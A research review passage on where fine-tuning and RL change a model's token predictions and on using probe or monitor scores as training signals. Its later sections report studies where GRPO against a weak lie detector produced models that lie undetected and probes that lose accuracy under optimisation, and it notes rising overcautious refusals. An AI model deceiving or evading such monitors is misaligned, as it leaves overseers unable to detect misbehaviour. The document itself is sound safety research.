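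Qi and colleagues measured gradients at each token position during further fine-tuning that weakened a model's refusals. The gradients were largest at the first few tokens, where the loss was also highest. This is consistent with unlikely targets producing larger gradients, but position could also have an effect, because the unlikely targets were also the early ones.

### One advantage for every token

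GRPO gives the word that decides a solution the same advantage as the comma after it. Averaged over many samples, however, the policy gradient does distinguish between them. At a given position, let $Q_v$ be the expected reward if the model continues with token $v$, and $V$ the expected reward before it chooses. The average push on the token's logit is

$$p_v\,(Q_v - V)$$

A policy gradient acts mainly where the model is uncertain and its choice affects the reward. Suppose two tokens lead to success 60% and 40% of the time. If each has a probability of 0.5, the average pushes are +0.05 and −0.05. If their probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, the pushes are only about +0.002 and −0.002. If both tokens lead to success equally often, there is no average push.

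Within a batch, the pressure from each token also depends on the size of its gradient. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, prove that the size of a sampled token's gradient at any layer lies between two multiples of $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. Nearly certain tokens therefore contribute almost nothing, just as under SFT. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic puzzles with GRPO. Updating only on tokens with a probability below 0.25 changed the model's probabilities in nearly the same pattern as updating on all tokens. Among tokens with a probability above 0.75 and a positive advantage, slightly fewer than half became more likely after a step.

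So tokens with equal advantages can have unequal influence, and the probabilities of many likely tokens change mainly because of updates meant for unlikely ones. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) warns that this kind of dominance by a few tokens increases the risk of reward hacking. Yang and colleagues reduced the weight of unlikely tokens and updated them separately. Together, these changes improved a smaller model's puzzle results by 46% over plain GRPO. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports that the imbalance reverses as samples become more off-policy, because clipping removes most of the contribution of unlikely tokens.

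### Which tokens change under RLVR?

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy of each next-token prediction in over a million tokens of Qwen3-8B's solutions to competition problems. Half of the predictions had an entropy below 0.01, and a fifth were above 0.672. The least certain predictions were often for words that set the direction of the reasoning, such as "however", "since" and "suppose". The most certain ones mostly completed words or expressions.

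Reinforcement learning largely preserved this pattern. Qwen3-14B-Base was trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty and lets probabilities rise further before clipping. After training, 87% of the positions in the most uncertain fifth were the same as before. Entropy changed mainly at the uncertain positions.

The researchers then applied the policy gradient only to the most uncertain 20% of tokens. Compared with training on every token, this gave similar results for the 8-billion-parameter model and raised the 32-billion-parameter model's scores by 7.7 and 11.0 points on AIME problems from two different years. Training on the other 80% did much worse. Low-entropy tokens have tiny gradients, so it makes sense that the model learned little from them. Wang and colleagues suggest that leaving them out improved the larger model's scores because including them reduces exploration.

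This need not conflict with Yang and colleagues' advice to reduce the influence of unlikely tokens, because entropy describes the model's whole distribution at a position, while probability describes only the token sampled there. The sampled token may well have a probability of 0.4 at an undecided position, and a token with a probability of 0.001 can turn up where the model was almost certain of something else. The two methods could therefore each help by removing a different source of noise.

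In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how RL changed the next-token predictions of Qwen2.5-32B. They had the trained models write solutions to AIME problems and, at every token, computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric, bounded relative of KL) between the trained and base models' predictions. The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL, a more conservative GRPO recipe. On average, it was highest at the start of a response and rose a little again at the end, but large changes could occur anywhere in an individual response.

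SFT changed many more positions, and its divergence was higher throughout the response, though it also peaked at the start. Again, both the data and the loss differed, so two DAPO runs on the same data give a cleaner comparison. The run with the stricter upper clipping limit changed fewer positions, but its largest changes were larger. So the details of the loss affect how the change is spread across tokens.

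Meng and colleagues also mixed the base and RL models during generation. The base model generated the solution, but the RL model supplied the token wherever their predictions differed by more than a threshold. In the reverse experiment, the RL model generated the solution and the base model supplied the tokens at those positions.

| RL model | Direction | Tokens replaced per response | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
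|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | RL tokens into base solutions | 38 (3.9%) | 8% → over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base tokens into RL solutions | 29 (5%) | 26% → about 8% |
| DAPO | RL tokens into base solutions | 280 (7.8%) | 8% → over 44% |
| DAPO | Base tokens into RL solutions | 173 (10.1%) | 45% → about 8% |

These results partly follow from the method. With a threshold of zero, the mixture is identical to the model that supplies the replacements, so if the two models agree at almost every position, the few remaining positions must account for the difference in accuracy. The gradual change in accuracy is more informative. The first few replacements already helped or hurt, and accuracy kept changing as more were made, so the gain doesn't depend on a single word.

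At the changed positions, the RL model's most probable token was usually among the base model's top three (over 80% of the time for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL). For DAPO, only about 5% of these tokens had a probability below 0.01 under the base model. We would expect this from a loss that can reinforce only the tokens the model samples.

### Training that reaches later tokens

If late tokens have little effect because the model already continues its own beginning well, developers can create late positions where the right continuation is unlikely. Qi and colleagues did this with recovery examples, which are responses that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. They applied the loss only to the refusal. In half of the examples the refusal came first as usual, and in the rest it came after up to 100 tokens of harmful text.

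They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 such examples, along with ordinary instruction examples to keep it useful. The KL divergence from the base model rose at later tokens of harmful answers. In tests where the response already had a harmful beginning, the rate of harmful results fell from 42–57% to 3–5%. The model's win rate on a general helpfulness test dropped only from 51.8% to 49.5%. This is also good evidence that position isn't the main obstacle, since the same SFT loss changed late predictions once the training examples required different ones.

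Recovery learned at one depth transfers only partly to others. Lyu and colleagues trained the same model to recover at many points in a response, each time choosing the point where the current model most favoured a harmful continuation. They compared this with recovery from a bad beginning and with ordinary refusal training. The table shows how often each model failed to recover, over several lengths of harmful text:

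| Training | Failures after a bad beginning | Failures later in a response |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75–84% | 77–86% |
| Recovery from a bad beginning | 4–21% | 18–34% |
| Recovery at many points | 7–21% | 3–6% |

The evaluation counted a response as a failure if its next 50 tokens contained no phrase from a list of refusals. This favors a model that repeats the phrases it was trained on, so the differences in actual harm may be smaller than the measured ones.

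Reinforcement learning needs the same help with coverage. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) starts some of the model's samples with another model's flawed reasoning, which is unsafe for harmful prompts and overcautious for harmless ones. The model must recover from this reasoning to get the reward, and what it learned carried over to responses it wrote from the start.

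Other methods change the loss itself. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) gives more weight to refusal tokens to which a safer model assigns a much higher probability than the reference model does. Bach and colleagues penalize the logits of base-favoured tokens and train the model towards an exaggerated version of the safety-trained model's predictions. This reduced failures after a bad beginning from 90% to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 86% to 44% in Qwen-2.5-7B. In Llama-2-7B the failure rate was 0.5%, compared with 0.8% for Qi and colleagues' recovery examples, so the more complicated loss had little advantage there. Base-favoured tokens became more frequent after training with Bach and colleagues' loss, which is further reason to doubt that they mark unfinished learning.

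A loss can also keep change away from particular tokens. For fine-tuning a model that already refuses well, Qi and colleagues multiply each token's SFT gradient by

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma(-\beta_t\,\delta_t)$$

where $\delta_t$ is the token's log-ratio to the model before this fine-tuning. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely. They set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token's probability has doubled, its weight is 0.4 if $\beta_t$ is 2 but still 0.97 if $\beta_t$ is 0.1.

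When Llama-2-7B-Chat is fine-tuned, the form of the loss determines which part of the response changes. After ordinary fine-tuning on a harmless summarization task, the model's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. With the weighted loss it rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good. The weighted loss reduced performance more on school-level maths, where accuracy was 37.4%, compared with 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning.

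Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, accept that a short span decides the rest of the response, so they have the model assess the user's intent and write an explicit decision to comply or refuse before each reply. They then use GRPO to reward the correct decision in the last turn of a conversation. The KL divergence between the models before and after this training was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and fell during the reply.

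The policy gradient predicts this fading when the reward depends almost entirely on the decision. Once the model has decided, the wording of the rest of the reply no longer affects the expected reward, so the average push on those tokens is close to zero, even though every token gets the same advantage. Restricting the gradient to the tokens up to the decision also worked, though the model then refused more harmless requests.

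For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average share of safe responses across five sets of multi-turn conversations rose from 59.9% to 66.3% with the new format alone and to 90.4% after training. On XSB, a test of needless refusals, the refusal rate also rose, from 30.0% to 54.4% for Llama and from 15.6% to 56.8% for Qwen3-8B. However, Ma and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as modest.

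## What happens when a monitor's score becomes part of the training signal?

A team that has a probe for toxicity or lying may want to use its score to train the model as well as to monitor it. But training could lower the score without improving the behaviour, which would leave the team without a reliable monitor. This risk depends partly on how the score is used in training.

A *differentiated penalty* includes the score in the loss, so backpropagation runs through the probe into the hidden states. When the score is a *scalar reward*, each sampled response gets one number, which a policy gradient uses like any other reward. When it is a *preference label*, the score only determines which of two responses is preferred, and a loss such as DPO then trains on the pair.

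### The term that policy-gradient code leaves out

Let $s_\theta(x,y)$ be the probe's score when the model in training processes the prompt $x$ and response $y$. The hidden states depend on the weights $\theta$, so the score of a fixed text can change during training. Suppose the developers want a high task reward $r$ and a low score:

$$J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big[r(x,y) - \lambda\, s_\theta(x,y)\big]$$

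The weights appear twice, in the probability of each response and inside the score, so the product rule gives two terms:

$$\nabla J = \underbrace{\sum_y \pi_\theta\,(r - \lambda s_\theta)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta}_{\text{response term}} \;-\; \underbrace{\lambda \sum_y \pi_\theta\,\nabla s_\theta}_{\text{probe term}}$$

*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) derives this form for any quantity that depends on the weights both directly and through sampling. The response term is the ordinary policy gradient, and it changes which responses the model writes. The probe term lowers the score of each response without changing its text.

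Suppose the model answers a prompt with a toxic reply with probability 0.2 and a polite one with probability 0.8, and their scores are 3 and −1. With $r = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$, the response term pushes the toxic reply's logit down by 0.64 and the polite one's up by 0.64. The probe term pushes both scores down, weighting each by the reply's probability, so it acts more on the polite reply (0.8) than on the toxic one (0.2).

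Standard policy-gradient code treats the reward as a fixed number and differentiates only the log-probabilities, so it omits the gradient through the probe. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026) gives this as the reason a probe in the reward puts no direct pressure on the activations.

The same shortcut is harmless for a KL penalty in the reward because the dropped term averages to zero. The corresponding term for the probe generally doesn't, so standard code doesn't follow the true gradient of $J$. This error helps here because the missing term would lower the probe's score without changing the text.

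A differentiated penalty keeps the probe term. If developers add the penalty to an SFT loss, it contributes only the probe term, because the text comes from a data set instead of being sampled from the model. A preference label contributes neither term. Once a pair is labeled, DPO raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the other, and its gradient is the same whether a probe, a text classifier or a person chose the preferred text.

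### Why the activations still move

All responses share the same weights, so training on some of them changes the hidden states of others. If a step uses responses $y_i$ with weights $c_i$ and learning rate $\eta$, the score of an unchanged text $y$ shifts by about

$$\Delta s(y) \approx \eta \sum_i c_i\; \nabla s_\theta(y)\cdot\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i)$$

A small enough gradient step on a differentiated penalty always lowers the score of the text it is computed on, unless the score's gradient is zero, while a policy gradient or DPO step can raise or lower it. To first order, the penalty on $y$ adds $-\eta\lambda\,\lVert\nabla s_\theta(y)\rVert^2$ to the change in the score. In a model with two weights, $\nabla s_\theta(y) = (1, 2)$ and $\lambda = 1$, the penalty lowers the score by $5\eta$. Reinforcing a response whose log-probability gradient is $(2, -1)$ leaves the score unchanged, and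 reinforcing one with gradient $(2, 0)$ raises it by $2\eta$.

Selection can still make these movements favour one direction. If the reward uses the model's own activations, responses with low scores get more reward, and training reinforces them regardless of why their scores were low. Over many steps, this could favour weight changes that lower scores in general. The gradient argument rules out direct pressure through the probe, but it doesn't guarantee that the probe will keep working.

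### Scoring with a frozen copy

Developers can keep the score from depending on the trained model's activations by running each response through a frozen copy of the original model and applying the probe to that copy's activations. The score then depends only on the text, so the probe term is zero.

*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (Wolf, Watts and colleagues, 2026) shows how complete this separation is. They trained a model to write exercises for another model, with the reward coming from a probe on a frozen Qwen3.5-4B. They also used the same frozen model and probe to train Mistral-7B, which has different activations, and the share of its programming exercises that were suitably difficult rose from 5.2% to 9.6%.

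The frozen copy and its probe together are an ordinary learned reward model. A comment under *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (Nanda, 2026) similarly describes a reward model with a linear head as basically a probe on the last hidden state. Training can therefore still favour text that the frozen copy scores wrongly, which is the usual weakness of reward models. Developers have to check separately whether the probe works on the trained model's own activations, which keep changing for other reasons.

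| Use of the score | Gradient through the probe | What happens to the score of an unchanged text |
|---|---|---|
| Differentiated penalty | Yes | The penalty pushes it down |
| Scalar reward from the model's own activations | No | It can move either way, with some selection for low scores |
| Scalar reward from a frozen copy | No | The frozen score stays fixed, but the model's own activations can drift |
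| Preference label from the original model | No | The label stays fixed, but the model's own activations can drift |

### Toxicity probes under DPO and SFT

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) tried both a preference label and a differentiated penalty. They used a version of Gemma-3-1B without alignment training and prompted it to respond to toxic comments from an online forum. Each probe was a logistic regression on the hidden states of layer 20, averaged over the response. A text classifier supplied the labels for fitting the probes.

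For DPO, the original model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 prompts. The response with the lowest toxicity score became the preferred one, and the one with the highest the rejected one. The scores came from the text classifier, one probe, or the average of ten probes.

For SFT, the model imitated 10,000 toxic comments. The purpose was to see whether a penalty could limit the harm when developers want to learn from unfiltered text. The loss was

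$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\, p_{\text{probe}}(h)$$

where $p_{\text{probe}}$ is the probe's estimate that the text is toxic, $\lambda$ is 1, and the gradient flows through the probe. With ten probes, training used one at a time and cycled through them.

Toxicity before training was 0.23 in the DPO experiment and 0.22 in the SFT experiment. After training, the results were:

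| Training | Toxicity | AUC, training probes | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, classifier ranks pairs | 0.11 | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 0.14 | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 0.15 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| SFT, no penalty | 0.38 | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| SFT, one probe | 0.35 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| SFT, ten probes | 0.35 | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

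Surprisingly, toxicity was easier to read from the hidden states after DPO on pairs ranked by probes than after DPO on pairs ranked by the text classifier. Perplexity on ordinary text was about the same in all three DPO runs, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the difference.

Wehner and Fritz scored the preference pairs once, using the original model's activations, and the DPO loss then contained only the two texts in each pair. If the classifier had chosen the same pairs as the probe, the two runs would have been identical, so any real difference must come from which pairs each ranker chose. The loss therefore doesn't support their suggestion that DPO has to tell preferred from rejected responses by their probe scores, which would give training a reason to preserve the features behind those scores.

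Probe-ranked pairs might differ mostly in ways that the original model already represents clearly, so training has less to reorganize. The measurement may also favour the probes, because the text classifier was also used to label responses as toxic in the evaluation. Training against that classifier may leave mostly borderline cases, which are harder for any probe to rank. Labelling the final responses with a different classifier would help to separate these explanations.

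The numbers are also noisy. Each condition had a single run, and the toxicity rates come from 100 prompts, so the three DPO models differ by at most four toxic replies. If the AUCs come from the same prompts, the 0.770 is based on only 11 toxic replies and has a standard error of about 0.09. The gap to 0.992 would then probably be real, but the gap to 0.926 might not be.

The SFT penalty achieved very little. Toxic replies fell from 38 to 35, which could easily be chance. In another test with ten probes, raising $\lambda$ from 1 to as much as 1,000 had no consistent effect on toxicity. The design probably explains this better than the probes themselves do. The SFT loss pushed the model to write toxic comments, and the penalty could change only the hidden states that went with those comments, not the comments themselves. The penalty also used the average hidden state of a whole batch, so its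 gradient was the same for every token, toxic or not.

The training probes' AUC fell by 0.03 with one probe and 0.02 with ten, while retrained probes did as well as before or slightly better. We would expect this if the penalty had moved the feature a little without erasing it, but differences this small could also be noise. Wehner and Fritz think the penalty lowered all the scores but kept their order, and that a lower threshold would therefore restore most of the accuracy. That can't explain the fall in AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores. They didn't report detection rates at a fixed threshold.

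The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the route either. The SFT runs trained the model to imitate toxic text, while the DPO runs trained it against such text, so they differed in loss, data and goal. A cleaner test would start from one set of the model's own responses and use the same probe as a penalty, a reward and a label in separate runs.

### Lie detectors at the labelling stage

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies a case with a stronger incentive to misbehave, in which the people who label responses prefer a lie unless a detector flags it. The dataset contains 65,000 examples. In each, the system prompt states several facts, a user asks about one of them, and the model can reply truthfully or deceptively. In one example, a company's app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance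 chief asks whether anything unusual has happened.

The detector was a logistic regression on a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fitted to 5% of the examples. Simulated labellers gave a reward of 1 to a truthful reply, 2 to a lie the detector missed and −1 to a lie it caught. They chose between replies according to the Bradley–Terry model, so they preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time. The same rewards imply that they preferred a detected lie to the truth 12% of the time, although the paper gives 5%.

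Cundy and Gleave trained one set of models on the labelled pairs with DPO. For another set, they first trained a reward model on the pairs and then ran GRPO against it. Neither method used the detector again, so no gradient passed through it.

The outcome depended heavily on the detector's *true positive rate* (TPR), the share of lies it catches. GRPO produced a model that lied in 8% of its responses when the TPR was 95%, and one that lied in 93% when the TPR was 57%. The change was abrupt, and GRPO models were mostly deceptive below a TPR of about 70%. Under DPO, deception rose gradually as the TPR fell and stayed below 25% at realistic TPRs. One DPO model, trained with a TPR of 82%, lied in 15% of its responses.

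A short calculation shows that GRPO's results depend on more than the average reward for lying. If the detector catches a fraction $t$ of lies, a typical lie earns

$$2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t$$

A truthful response gets a reward of 1, which is more than a lie gets on average whenever the monitor's true positive rate (TPR), $t$, is above one third. At a TPR of 57%, the average lie gets only 0.29. Lying was therefore the better choice only if the model's lies got more reward than average, and GRPO can find such lies by sampling.

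The reward model can reward undetected lies only if it has learned to recognize them, and a better detector leaves fewer of them in the training data. In a version of the reward model trained on the exact rewards, recall for undetected lies fell from about 70% to 35% as the detector's true positive rate rose from 60% to 88%. GRPO with this stronger reward model also needed a more accurate detector to produce honest models. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the change in recall is large enough to explain the sudden shift in behaviour. But a policy gradient keeps raising the probability of whichever kind of response earns more reward, so a small change in the rewards can reverse the result if it changes which kind earns more.

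The strength of the KL penalty, $\beta$, mattered most when the detector was mediocre. When the detector's true positive rate (TPR) was about 70%, roughly 90% of responses were undetected lies at $\beta$ below 0.05, and deception fell towards zero as $\beta$ rose. When the TPR was about 90%, $\beta$ made much less difference.

Suppose the reference model tells an undetected lie once in 1,000 responses and the reward model scores it one point above the truth. According to the formula for the optimum with a KL penalty, such lies outnumber truthful replies once $\beta$ falls below roughly $1/\ln 1{,}000$, or about 0.14. The penalty helped because the reference model, which had been through a round of SFT, rarely lied. With a dishonest reference model, the same penalty would help preserve the lying.

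DPO looks much safer in the corresponding test, where its deception rate stayed below 10% at every value of $\beta$, but the test doesn't show how DPO would behave with a small $\beta$ and a weak detector. The detector had a TPR of about 90%, and GRPO's results hardly depended on $\beta$ with that detector either. The optimizer, AdamW, also largely cancels $\beta$'s effect on the size of DPO's steps.

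Cundy and Gleave attribute the gap between the methods to exploration. DPO trains on two fixed responses per prompt, so it mostly learns how often the labellers prefer the truth, while GRPO can search for responses with high rewards. This explanation fits the results, but it has as much to do with where the responses come from as with the form of the loss. The DPO runs also had an SFT term on the preferred responses, and the GRPO runs had a bonus for varied output. Running DPO on fresh samples labelled by the same reward model would test the explanation directly.

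GRPO's deception rate ranged from 8% to 93% even though no gradients passed through the detector, so keeping gradients out was evidently not enough to ensure honesty. Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector with a true positive rate above 90%, strong regularization towards an honest model, off-policy training, and separate monitors that are not used for labelling. They tested on one data set, and models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend with size.

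### Features as rewards

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes as a cheap substitute for fact-checking. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to correct its own false claims in long answers about subjects such as law, biology and history. To label data for the probes, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro check claims with web search.

Their system works in four steps:

1. A probe finds the individual factual claims in an answer.
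2. Another probe estimates whether each claim is false.
3. For each claim that this probe flags, the model decides in a separate context whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and writes the result.
4. A further probe scores the retraction or correction (there is one for each), using the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original model.

The reward is this last score multiplied by the original model's ratings of whether the text is legible and on topic. Prasad and colleagues trained for 360 steps with CISPO, the policy-gradient method that caps the probability ratio.

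The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but only 10 of those points came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which led to fewer false claims later in the answer. The corrections themselves accounted for the other 13. The system generated 32 candidate corrections for each flagged claim and used the probes to pick the best.

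Much of the reduction didn't require reinforcement learning. According to Goodfire's summary of its own paper, *Features as Rewards*, inserting corrections from the untrained model already gave a 24.9-point reduction through their effect on later text. Training also had an effect, since the share of successful corrections rose over the run.

The trained model averaged 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so making fewer claims doesn't explain its drop in errors. Most benchmark scores changed by a point or less, although MMLU fell from 69.2 to 67.2. The evaluation used the same Gemini pipeline that labelled the probes' training data, so it could repeat some of the mistakes in those labels. Prasad and colleagues also checked samples by hand.

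They also tested whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model's own activations. When the probes read these activations to choose the best of 32 corrections, success rates were about the same as when they read the frozen copy's. This is encouraging, but it comes from one seed, and choosing the best candidate depends only on ranking, so the scores could have shifted in scale without affecting the result. The probes that detect false claims, whose scores were not part of the reward, caught 56% of the trained model's hallucinations at a fixed threshold, and 85% of the claims they flagged were hallucinations. Without the same figures for the original model, we can't tell whether training made these probes less accurate.

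Prasad and colleagues estimate that scoring the first 300 training steps cost $3,818 with probes and would have cost about $344,000 with Gemini and web search.

Wolf and colleagues used a probe for a similar reason. A good exercise is one that the target model solves sometimes but not always, and checking this normally takes many attempts. Their probe predicted whether the target model would solve an exercise one to three times in eight attempts. Its balanced accuracy on programming exercises was only 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Even so, RL on the probe's score raised the share of suitable exercises from 10.1% to 20.0%, which the researchers confirmed by having the target model attempt them.

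The frozen copy didn't prevent the trained model from overusing a kind of text that the probe scored highly. After training, the most common topic, putting things in order, made up 74% of the exercises, compared with 32% for the most common topic before training. Taking the lower of two probes' scores reduced this only to 69%, and the share of suitable exercises fell to 17.3%. A stronger KL penalty also gave more variety and fewer suitable exercises. With a KL coefficient of 0.02, training on mathematics exercises collapsed completely.

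A highly accurate probe can still be a poor reward. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) found that a linear probe on a small Qwen model could identify correct solutions to arithmetic puzzles almost perfectly. When they added the probe's score to the RL reward, performance collapsed. A probe's accuracy on existing responses is therefore weak evidence of how well it will rank the responses that training later produces.

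*Steering RL Training* compares two ways of using a monitor in coding tasks where the model could earn reward by cheating. Subtracting a penalty from the reward reduced cheating more than discarding flagged responses did, but it also hurt coding performance more when the monitor was less accurate. Results varied enough between runs that the researchers call it critical to use multiple seeds, which is a reason to be cautious about the single-seed results above.

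### Should developers train on interpretability signals?

Some researchers think developers should never train on a monitor's score. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes two well-known statements of this view. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that optimizing against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly selects for thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique", because developers need those tools to find out when a model is misbehaving. On this view, even a successful training run isn't worth it, because developers lose evidence they can't easily replace.

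Byrnes agrees about straightforward training of language models, but makes an exception for systems that store beliefs and desires separately, as he thinks the brain does. In such a system, a detector could read the beliefs and set a reward that updates only the desires, so training wouldn't directly change what the detector reads. He later added that this could still reinforce bad plans that happened to go undetected. In a language model, the same weights store both beliefs and desires, and nobody has shown how to separate the two without a loss of performance.

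A less strict position allows training on some internal signals if developers keep independent monitors for testing. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) accepts that naive training through a probe makes the probe useless, but defends rewards from a frozen copy. It suggests using fast tools such as probes and sparse autoencoders for training, and slower, more thorough ones for final testing. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* similarly says developers should keep some measures that are uncorrelated with the ones they train on.

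However, it is hard to show that monitors are independent. Wehner and Fritz's ten probes all read the same layer and learned from the same classifier's labels, so they could easily share its mistakes, even though their average cosine similarity of only 0.25 suggests diversity. Goodfire acknowledges the broader problem that many interpretability tools rest on the same assumptions about how models represent information. A held-back monitor is most convincing if it uses a different method and labels, and if developers have shown that it still detects known cases after training.

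Nanda prefers to judge each use by how the score enters training and by the setting. He worries more about gradients through a probe than about a scalar reward, and he expects training on a signal to work better when the desired behaviour is an easy alternative. Reducing hallucinations may be such a case, since a model can often admit that it doesn't know. He is also wary of repeatedly refitting a probe during training, because that would put pressure on whether any probe can read the property, not just on one fixed direction. If the probe is frozen, he thinks developers can probably fit a new one afterwards. The retrained probes in Wehner and Fritz's SFT runs fit this expectation, but only for a small model and a weak penalty.

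Nanda also questions how much would be lost if training made interpretability tools less reliable. He doesn't yet trust any lie detector, so he doesn't assume that interpretability will be useful for final tests. He wants researchers to find out which methods damage which tools. A critic in the comments replies that this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place, because companies will assume a useful method is safe until someone proves otherwise. The same general concern applies to monitors of written reasoning, since a signal may lose its value as evidence once developers train on it.

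The experiments don't support treating all three routes as equally dangerous, but they also give little support for using any of them against deception. The successful cases had an independent check. Wolf and colleagues could run the target model, and Prasad and colleagues could look up the facts. Their probes took fewer resources than these checks, which were still available to show whether training had worked. Developers would most like to use internal signals where no such check exists, for example to find out whether a model is sincere, but a falling score is much harder to interpret in those cases.
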